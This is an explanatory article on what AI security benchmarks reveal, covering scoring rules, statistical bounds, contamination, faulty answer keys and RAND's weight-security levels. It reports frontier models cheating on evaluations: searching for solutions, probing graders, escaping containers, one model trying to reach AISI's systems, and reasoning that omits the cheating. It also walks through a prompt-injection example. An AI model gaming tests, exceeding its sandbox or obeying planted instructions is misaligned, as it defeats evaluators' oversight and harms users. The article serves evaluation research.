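# What security benchmarks show about an AI developer's own security practice

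## What do security benchmarks and security programmes consist of?

A security benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, with a rule for marking them, that measures how an AI model performs on computer security problems. A security programme consists of the people, rules, safeguards and routines that an organisation uses to protect its systems over the years. AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and they employ security teams to keep intruders away from that model, the code behind it and their customers' data. The two are easy to confuse because the same company is associated with both and both are described as "security". How much a good score tells an outsider about the company's own protection depends on what the benchmark tests and what the programme includes.

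### Items, scoring rules and totals

A benchmark consists of items, which are test cases scored separately. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the parts of a benchmark with a fictional example, BrokenBench. The model works as an agent, meaning that it can run commands and act on the results. It receives a set of C programs, each in its own container (a sealed-off compartment of a computer) and each with a known vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. For each program, the agent has to name the type of flaw, find the function that contains it and write an exploit, which is code that proves the flaw exists by triggering it. The correct answers are stored outside the container, where the agent should not be able to reach them.

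Each program is one item. The scoring rule turns the agent's work on that item into a mark, and the total is usually the average of the marks:

total score = (mark on item 1 + mark on item 2 + … + mark on item N) / N

Suppose an agent is tested on ten programs. It solves six completely. On two more it gets the type and the function right but cannot produce a working exploit, and on the last two it gets none of these three parts right. If only a complete solution counts, the score is 6/10, or 60%. If each part earns a third of a mark, the score is (6 + 2 × 2/3)/10, or about 73%. Because the same answers can produce different scores, a score means little without its scoring rule. This is true even of a benchmark without faults, though some benchmarks also have faults that inflate the score.

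### Skill, code and resistance

Most well-known security benchmarks measure skill at security tasks, mainly attack. Cybench, as Abdelnabi and colleagues describe it, contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges, contest exercises in which the competitor breaks into a deliberately weak system and retrieves a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. In CyberGym, which is larger, the agent has to reproduce 1,507 vulnerabilities from real programs. Models have improved so fast that testers keep needing harder tests. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the testing lab Irregular, which works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a new benchmark in late June 2026. Its tasks include running code on a remote machine, turning a limited account into a powerful one and getting into a restricted network.

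Other benchmarks measure the security of code that the model writes. In BaxBench, the model writes the server side of a web application. The graders run functional tests to check whether the application works, then attack it with exploits. DualGauge also scores function and security together. Both scores are needed because a program that passes all its functional tests may still let a stranger read the whole database, and one that rejects every request is secure but useless.

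A third group measures how well the model resists attacks, mainly prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's emails, one of which might contain an instruction to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the assistant forwards them. AgentDojo places agents in simulated settings like this, with email or banking tools, and records separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

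A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Skill at finding flaws in someone else's program does not guarantee careful code, and neither prevents an assistant from following instructions in a planted email. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that existing benchmarks for agents focus almost entirely on offensive skill or on resistance to manipulation. They knew of none that tests together whether an agent is effective at security work and whether it is safe to deploy, both of which a buyer would want to know.

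Gary McGraw, a software security specialist and co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, believes that today's benchmarks tend to measure how well AI systems perform security tasks, not how secure the systems are (Goldman, 2026, *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*). When his institute announced *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), it complained that benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance.

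McGraw's distinction fits Cybench and CyberGym exactly, because a model that is good at exploiting weaknesses in other systems may still have poor defences of its own. It fits AgentDojo less well, since a prompt-injection test does probe the defences of the system under test, though only against attacks the test's builders thought of. That system is still a model, or an agent built around one. No item in any of these benchmarks involves the developer's staff, passwords, suppliers or the physical security of its data centre.

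### What a developer has to protect

A developer's most valuable digital asset is usually its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why thieves would target them first. Training takes enormous computing power, data and expertise, and RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model was then estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief with the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but this is harder to keep secret, and an expert might infer it from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

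Training code and know-how are harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the earlier RAND work to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. This knowledge is in source code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of it away, and no software fix can fully prevent that. The paper's main remedy is to split the knowledge up, so that few people hold a complete insight and only those who need a piece of it have access.

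User data, a more familiar asset, consists of the conversations, files and account details that customers hand over. A developer may also have a newer kind of asset, AI agents that write code and run experiments inside its own network with their own passwords and permissions. It has to protect these agents from outsiders and protect the network from the agents. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security work would be most cost-effective. The top ten included the study of cases in which an advanced AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it.

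### The disciplines of a security programme

Protecting these assets takes consistent practices at every stage of each system's life, from first design to shutdown. Suppose a developer wants an internal service that lets its researchers work with a new model without being able to copy the weights.

The team begins by writing down requirements, for instance that no single employee can move the weights off the server. In threat modelling, it then works out who might want the weights, what access they might already have and how they would try to steal them. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, including exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-in. Secure design means choosing a structure that meets the requirement, such as a narrow interface that returns the model's answers but has no function for reading out the weights. Reviewers, preferably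 people who did not build the service, check the design and the code for mistakes. Supplier control covers everything the team gets from outside, such as software libraries, chips, cloud services and contractors.

Access control sets what each person is allowed to do, and it has to be updated as people change jobs or leave. Patching repairs flaws discovered after release and continues for as long as the service runs. The breach at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with an unpatched flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. According to RAND, the fix had been available for more than two years. Incident response covers who notices when an attack gets through, who decides what to do, what the company shuts down and whom it tells.

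Apostol Vassilev, who leads research on AI security at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told the meeting Goldman attended that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every hostile prompt. Companies therefore have to keep looking for new attacks and updating their defences, and plan to limit the damage from the attacks that succeed.

A control is a specific safeguard within a programme, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, or the log that records who approved. Security by design is broader. It means deciding the security requirements before building, and designing the system to meet them. A common alternative is to build the system first and then look for weaknesses. The narrow interface in the example is security by design if the team chose it because of the requirement about copying. If a team instead gave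 every researcher full read access and added an alarm for large downloads after a scare, the alarm would be a control but not security by design.

### NIST's framework and RAND's levels

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a general reference for secure development, for any software and any size of company. The latest text is a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025). Its recommendations fall into four groups: prepare people, processes and technology; protect the software from tampering and unauthorised access; release software with as few vulnerabilities as possible; and find the vulnerabilities that remain, respond to them and stop similar ones from recurring. Booth and colleagues argue that the earlier in development a team deals with security, the less effort and money it needs to reach the same level, a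 principle known as "shifting left". They count wrong assumptions about whom to trust and outdated risk analyses as vulnerabilities, alongside coding errors. The draft adds two practices, one for improvement over time and one for reliable updates. Comments on it closed on 30 January 2026, and at the end of May NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1, from February 2022, as the final version. A companion document that NIST completed in July 2024 adds practices for developing AI models. The framework describes outcomes, and each organisation chooses its own tools and decides which practices apply based on its own risk assessment. A developer's statement that it follows the SSDF therefore doesn't show which practices it chose or how it carries them out.

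RAND's scheme is narrower and more concrete. It covers only the theft of model weights and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can likely stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The researchers drew on the literature and interviews with about thirty experts, including security staff at leading AI companies.

| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop | Some of the measures |
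|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | A second proof of identity at login; basic staff training; internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; supplier reviews; outside security reviews; basic policies for security by design; compliance with NIST's SSDF |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; narrow interfaces to the weights; an insider-threat programme |
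| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage of weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

RAND calls the list of measures for each level a "benchmark", meaning a reference to compare oneself with rather than a test with items and scores. RAND warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

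RAND observes that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because each can be an independent path to the weights. A thief can take a forgotten copy from a badly protected machine, however good the defences around the original. This makes a security programme different from the BrokenBench average, where a strong result on one item offsets a weak result on another.

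### How well developers protect their weights

Someone has to examine a developer from the inside to find out how secure it is. In an audit, a person or firm gathers evidence about an organisation and compares that evidence with stated requirements. The evidence can include design documents, access logs, interviews and tests of particular controls, and an auditor may sum up the result in a certificate or a rating. Methods for auditing AI companies are still immature. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among the field's priorities. Three of the people who wrote the paper work for Irregular, which sells such audits and helped to design the study. The paper discloses this, and reviewers without a financial interest checked it.

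Without published audits, outsiders must rely mostly on developers' own commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, found that the security of model weights varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly RAND's SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some improvements could come quickly, but securing the hardware supply chain and the facilities would probably take years.

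As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The two statements are compatible if a leak by someone with access does not count as theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence of security than it seems because, according to RAND, most intrusions by highly capable attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

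## What does a benchmark score establish about the model?

A benchmark score shows how well a model did on a particular set of items in a particular configuration. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model resists prompt injection in daily use or could break into a real system. They can infer this from the score only if the configuration matches the one in use, the items resemble problems outside the test, the answer key is right, and the model got its score by solving the problems. In 2026 researchers reported failures of each of these conditions. A conclusion about the company behind the model would need further assumptions.

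### The configuration behind a score

Testers run a model inside a scaffold, the software that passes it instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results. They also choose which tools the model has and how long it may reason.

EVMbench, a benchmark for smart contract security, shows how much these choices matter. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money, so a thief who finds a flaw can take it immediately, usually for good. OpenAI released the benchmark in February 2026 with Paradigm, an investment firm, and OtterSec, a security firm. At launch it contained 120 known flaws from 40 past security reviews. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three kinds of task: finding flaws in the code, repairing them without breaking the program, and draining a contract's funds on an isolated test blockchain.

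The original EVMBench evaluation covered 14 configurations and mostly ran each model in its own maker's scaffold, so the model's contribution could not be separated from the scaffold's. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the detection and exploitation tasks with more configurations, 26 for detection and 15 for exploitation. In five of six comparisons, the same model scored higher in an open-source scaffold than in a vendor's, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. GPT-5.2 scored 8 points higher on exploitation at its low reasoning setting than at its highest. The best detection score was similar to the original (47.5%, against 45.6%), but the models' ranking changed considerably, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5.3-Codex as the top model in exploitation. Hints from people had an even larger effect, raising one agent's exploitation score in the original study from 65.2%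 to 95.7%.

A single model name can refer to more than one version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces a disagreement about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to this ambiguity. Some testers had used an early internal version, which was about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A later version, from April, was much stronger.

A model's score also depends on the wording of the prompt. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of real functions, one with a vulnerability and one with it fixed, and asked them to choose one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.89. When the researchers explicitly asked for the more secure version, the average rose by only 0.02 or 0.03, but Codestral 2508, a coding model, fell from 0.68 to 0.61 on C and C++ code. Because the models only choose between two snippets,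 the score also doesn't cover the design of the surrounding program.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a developer tests an email assistant with 100 planted instructions, and the assistant ignores all of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the assistant follows a planted instruction with probability p, and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean run over n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

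(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A perfect result on 100 tests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Even a 3% failure rate can matter because attackers can try more than once. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of working at least once in 100 independent tries. The table combines the two calculations.

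| Clean tests, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance that an attack with that rate works at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The 63% figure assumes that the tries are independent, which is a strong assumption. If an attacker sends the same message 100 times to an assistant that always responds the same way, 100 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. If the attacker learns from each refusal, later tries are more likely to succeed than the first. The service around the model also affects the odds. A rule that blocks an account after ten suspicious messages would cut the 63% to about 10%, at least until the attacker opened another account.

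A bigger problem is that the 3/n bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same population as the test items, and attackers don't choose at random. Suppose the assistant ignores every planted instruction except those written as a legal notice in Welsh, and these make up one in 100,000 of the attacks from which the testers draw. The bound is still correct on average, because the average failure rate is only 0.001%. But a random test of 100 items will almost certainly miss the weakness, and even a test of 3,000 items will miss it 97% of the time, while an attacker who discovers it will succeed every time. To find the worst attack, testers have to search for it as an attacker would. If they find nothing, their confidence depends on how well they searched, and no formula can calculate it.

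For tests of attacking skill, the danger is underestimating the model. A low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, because the testers may have chosen a poor scaffold or given the model too little time. Testers can't always run more trials to find out. Some of those interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release. Researchers often share a single connection and soon reach its usage limit.

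### Models that get round the test

The formulas also assume that the grader marks each item correctly. Abdelnabi and colleagues identify three weaknesses in security evaluations, the first being that an agent can attack the benchmark itself. In BrokenBench, their fictional example, an agent that is good at breaking into systems may find it easier to break out of its container and read the answers than to find a subtle flaw in a well-written program. It would then get full marks without analysing any of the programs. The skill the benchmark is meant to measure also makes cheating possible, so they want the test environment to be more secure than the programs under attack.

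In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models try to cheat without any encouragement. An AI monitor read the full record of each run in AISI's own capture-the-flag tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or against the rules, and the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Typical examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

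All five models in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the runs were independent, each rate has a margin of error of about two to three points, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three GPT models could be due to chance. AISI found no link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and attributes the differences largely to training methods. It considers the rates minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

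These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's marks were false. AISI staff read the transcripts before the institute publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated one. Evaluators at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation counted successful cheating and found a much lower rate. In at least 0.3% of their Cybench logs, a model had solved the challenge by cheating, for instance by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. The risk of inflated scores is greater when testers don't read the transcripts.

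In one of AISI's tests, staff had set up a task incorrectly, which made it unsolvable. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend strong isolation, backed up by canaries. A canary is a random value hidden where an honest solver has no reason to look. If it turns up in an agent's work, the agent has looked somewhere it shouldn't have, and the testers should discard the score. Canaries work well for detecting theft of the answer file, but they can't expose an agent that finds someone else's public walkthrough. The researchers also suggest having agents try to cheat before the real test. If such an agent hasn't broken the environment after spending,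 say, $10,000 on computing, testers could treat the environment as secure enough, though the researchers admit that this is no guarantee.

### Items that age

The second weakness is staleness. If BrokenBench came out in 2024, by 2026 most of its flaws would have public fixes and detailed write-ups. A model trained in 2026 might score higher because it had read the solutions (known as contamination), and the benchmark would contain none of the kinds of flaw discovered since its release. Security researchers have relied on outdated data before. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to datasets for detecting network intrusions that were released in the early 1990s, became obsolete within two years, and stayed in common use for more than a decade. They also suspect that training on the format of capture-the-flag contests can help a model even if it hasn't seen the test's challenges.

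About 36 of the 40 codebases in EVMbench date from before August 2025, so their flaws and the reports on them were public before most of the tested models came out. EVMbench cuts off web access during the test so that an agent can't look up the answers, but the model may have learned them in training.

To avoid this problem, Peng and colleagues collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, too late for the training data of any model they tested. Five agents tried to reproduce each theft, and all 110 attempts failed. The best exploitation score on EVMbench had been 72.2%. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because the new task was also harder. The agents had no hints, and they had to collect information from a copy of the real blockchain, prepare the tokens for the attack and finish with a profit. The best detection score rose from 47.5% on the older flaws to 65% on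 the recent ones. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) adds that all or nearly all of the eight agents tested for detection found the flaws behind six of the incidents, which followed well-known patterns, while none found the flaws behind four others.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the 72% doesn't carry over to realistic attacks, but it can't distinguish the effect of memory from that of difficulty. The 110 failures also don't prove that the agents can't succeed. By the formula above, each agent's result of 0 out of 22 is consistent with a success rate of up to about 13% on thefts like these. Pooling the 110 attempts would give a lower figure, but the attempts aren't independent, because all five agents faced the same 22 incidents. The tests also date from late February and early March 2026 and didn't include any of the five models in AISI's July study.

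OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for ordinary programming, because scores had come to reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI explains this in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* and advises other developers to stop reporting the scores.

As a remedy, Abdelnabi and colleagues propose refreshing the items regularly, as statisticians update the basket of goods behind a consumer price index. A changing set makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, so they suggest keeping some stable items alongside the new ones. Automation could help, as TOSSS shows. It takes its pairs of functions from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a program can add new pairs as engineers fix more flaws. But the published TOSSS scores come from an existing dataset that includes flaws from as far back as 2019, so they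 have the usual contamination problem.

Unpublished flaws would be the freshest test items, but they are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on serious flaws that nobody had published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

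### Wrong answers in the key

New test items don't make a score reliable if their answers are wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, examined the part of EVMbench that came from reviews after August 2025. It concluded that four of the flaws the benchmark labels high-severity can't be exploited in practice. One supposedly lets a trader cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. According to OpenZeppelin, the first cancellation erases the owner's address from the order, and the contract doesn't allow an order without an owner to be cancelled. Another depends on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to a huge number, but the version of the programming language in use stops the transaction instead.

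An agent loses the mark for correctly reporting no flaw in such code and gains it for making the same mistake as the answer key. If every item counts equally, four wrong labels out of 120 can shift a detection score by 3.3 points. That is within the range of scaffold effects that Peng and colleagues measured, and enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

OpenZeppelin sells the human expertise that it recommends for checking benchmarks, but its objections concern public code, so other specialists can check them. The audit does not establish an error rate for the whole benchmark, because all four disputed labels come from the security review of one blockchain, Tempo. OpenAI added that review to material drawn mostly from public auditing contests. The labels on the older contest items may be more or less accurate.

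OpenAI's announcement now lists 117 flaws instead of the original 120. It doesn't explain the change or mention the audit, so the two may be unrelated. OpenAI says its own checks included expert review by Paradigm and automated agents that looked for faulty tasks. It also acknowledges that the detection task's grader can't reliably tell whether a reported problem that isn't in the answer key is a real flaw the human auditors missed or a false alarm. As a result, false alarms don't lower the score. An agent could do well by reporting everything that looks suspicious, which would be of little help to an engineer who had to check the list.

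OpenZeppelin recommends that every flaw in a benchmark come with an exploit that others can reproduce, and that designers set up a procedure for disputes. This takes a lot of expert time. For *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task in a coding benchmark.

Sometimes a model gives no usable answer to a benchmark item. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small language models on five common benchmarks, four for safety and one for bias. In the safety tests, a harmful reply scores 0, a safe one 1 and an ambiguous one 0.5. Ambiguous replies were very common. Small models often answer a dangerous request with nonsense, which is neither harmful nor a refusal. A model that produced only nonsense would score 0.5, while a competent model that refused 40% of the requests and complied with the rest would score 0.4. If ambiguous replies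 counted as 0, the competent model would rank higher. The paper found that reasonable scoring changes of this kind altered the rankings substantially, even though the models' replies stayed the same.

### Runs that differ

The third weakness Abdelnabi and colleagues describe is runtime uncertainty, the variation in an agent's behavior between runs. Given the same prompt, an agent can write secure code in one run and insecure code in another. Most benchmarks report a single run or an average, which hides this variation.

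Two assistants can each resist 95% of attacks on a 100-item test and still have different weaknesses. Suppose the first always fails on the same five items, while the second fails on any item 5% of the time, at random. Over 20 runs of the whole test, the first still fails on only those five items, but the second fails at least once on about 64 of the 100. The first assistant's developer has five specific faults to repair, whereas the second assistant will eventually fail against almost any attacker who keeps trying. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore ask testers to run each item several times and report the worst result, the spread of results and the frequency of serious failures, as well as the average.

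An agent's own code can also distort its score. In BrokenBench, an agent might write a small program to feed random input to its target. If a bug in that program makes it crash, and the grader only checks for a crash, the agent gets credit for finding a flaw it created. Outside material, such as vulnerability databases and online write-ups, can reveal the answer or supply a false one.

Benchmark introspection, a proposed remedy for these problems, means inspecting the runs. Testers record what the agent wrote, which tools it used and which files it opened, then check whether it solved the problem as intended. The recording has to happen outside the agent's reach, and the agent's own account is a poor substitute. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Claude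 Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the step in question in 87% of the cases in which it cheated. Reviewers also need to know the intended solution. NIST evaluators found that their automated transcript review caught shortcuts more reliably when they gave it the intended solution to each task.

Fixing faults in a benchmark can change its results. CVE-Bench tests agents' ability to attack known vulnerabilities. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post on the ddkang blog, reports that agents' success rates fell after the benchmark's designers fixed two faults that had let agents succeed without carrying out the intended attack.

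### Scores near the ceiling

Even an honest score on a sound benchmark is much less informative once every strong model scores close to 100%, as happened with several public cyber benchmarks in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative enough about its best models. It ran only 35 of the 40 challenges, and by the calculation above, a perfect result on 35 is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 8% on similar challenges. The test also can't show which of two models with perfect scores is better.

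Saturation also misled people who compared GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that scores on many of the benchmarks first used for the comparison were close to the maximum, so the two models looked more alike than they were. A benchmark can saturate below 100%. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst argues that some of the remaining failures on CyberGym's standard task don't cleanly reflect what a model can do. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-based attack testing, told Axios that by late 2025 public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". His company has an interest in that conclusion, and "useless" is too strong, because a full score on a sound test still establishes a minimum level of skill, which matters to anyone worried about misuse.

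Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it.

### Judging the benchmark itself

Few readers of a score have time to look for all these faults. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, a rating system for benchmarks, to help them. The paper draws on a study of 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 measures that reduce the danger. It sorts the failures into five groups: whether the marks are correct, whether they are consistent, whether the items cover what they claim to, whether users can understand the result, and whether the benchmark will last.

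BenchRisk multiplies each failure's severity by its likelihood to get its risk, and starts with every likelihood at 1.0. A benchmark earns points for the risk its designers remove. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. Restricting access lowers the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the benchmark gains 0.56 points. BenchRisk then rescales the totals to run from 0 to 100.

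Most of the 26 benchmarks scored poorly on longevity. AILuminate, a commercial safety test, scored 75 and the private version of the ARC-AGI puzzles scored 52, while none of the others scored above 28. Most of the benchmarks come from academics, who publish their test items so that colleagues can repeat the work, and published items end up in training data. Keeping the items secret would help, but outsiders could not then check them for errors. In the EVMbench audit, OpenZeppelin could find the disputed labels because OpenAI had released the items.

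The ratings depend heavily on judgement. When five of the researchers separately rated one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, and their overall agreement was moderate (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The paper discloses that some of them had also helped to create AILuminate, the top-rated benchmark. A high rating means only that a benchmark's designers report having taken sensible precautions, so the answer key may still be unchecked.

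None of the 26 benchmarks that BenchRisk rates is a cybersecurity benchmark, so it has no rating for Cybench, CyberGym or EVMbench. Someone who wants to rely on one of these can still use BenchRisk's list of failures to question the benchmark's designers, starting with who has seen the answers and how often a developer may run the test again.

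## What can be inferred from the score about the developer?

A bank that wants an AI assistant for its staff might read that a developer's new model resisted 99% of prompt injections, and conclude that the developer will keep the bank's files safe. To get from the score to the company, the bank has to accept four premises:

- The items represent the model's behaviour.
- The configuration in the test matches the one in use.
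- The result comes from the developer's security practice, and not from the scale of the model or from tuning to the test.
- The same practice protects the developer's weights, infrastructure and suppliers.

If any of these premises is false, the score may still be accurate, but it no longer supports the conclusion about the company. A better benchmark can strengthen the support for the premises about items and configuration, but even a perfect one would leave the other two in doubt.

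### From the items to the model

A benchmark can only detect the weaknesses it tests for, so any others don't affect the score. BaxBench checks for 13 types of weakness and runs between one and four security tests on each application the model writes, according to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026).

Results also vary with the kind of work the model does. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no hint of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate was 8.9% when it called tools directly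 and 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. A buyer who saw only the tool result would therefore expect about half the actual rate for computer use.

A model with a low average can also fail in many scenarios. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37. They beat all 13 models in the competition, even though Gray Swan AI, which ran it, worked with several of the models' developers, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors.

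Some behaviour appears only when a model is in use. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it introduced a 24-hour review to look for signs that the model might act against its developers' intentions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by Anthropic's own account, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored use inside the company. Anthropic was most worried about long tasks on networked machines, which were hard to test in advance. A benchmark of short, isolated items would be even less likely to catch such behaviour.

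### From the test to the product

Even a representative set of items tests only the configuration the testers chose. In the prompt-injection competition, the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning for all but three models, to be fair to models without it, though customers often leave it on. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed a collection of successful attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% on the version with it. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests the reasoning setting affects resistance to attack as well as hacking skill.

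The competition also differed from real use in ways that made attacks easier in some respects and harder in others. Attackers could read the whole conversation before they wrote their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find this out. But attackers in the competition had only one turn with the agent and couldn't adapt to its answer, as a patient attacker would. Dziemian and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as measures of security in real deployments.

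The safeguards around a model can also differ between customers. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that flag dangerous requests, alongside Mythos Preview. They don't block anything in the limited release to trusted defenders, according to hugobowne's digest. Anthropic plans to block prohibited uses and most high-risk uses in future general-release models with strong hacking skills. Two customers could therefore use models with the same Cybench score but have very different protection against misuse by their own staff.

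### Practice, scale or tuning

Suppose the score does describe the product. The bank still needs to know why it is good.

A high score on a test of hacking skill mostly shows that the developer's model is generally capable. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how often two Anthropic models turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic trained the model, but older statistics from many developers support this explanation.

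In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked which safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and extracted the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a general capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and −100% opposite ones.

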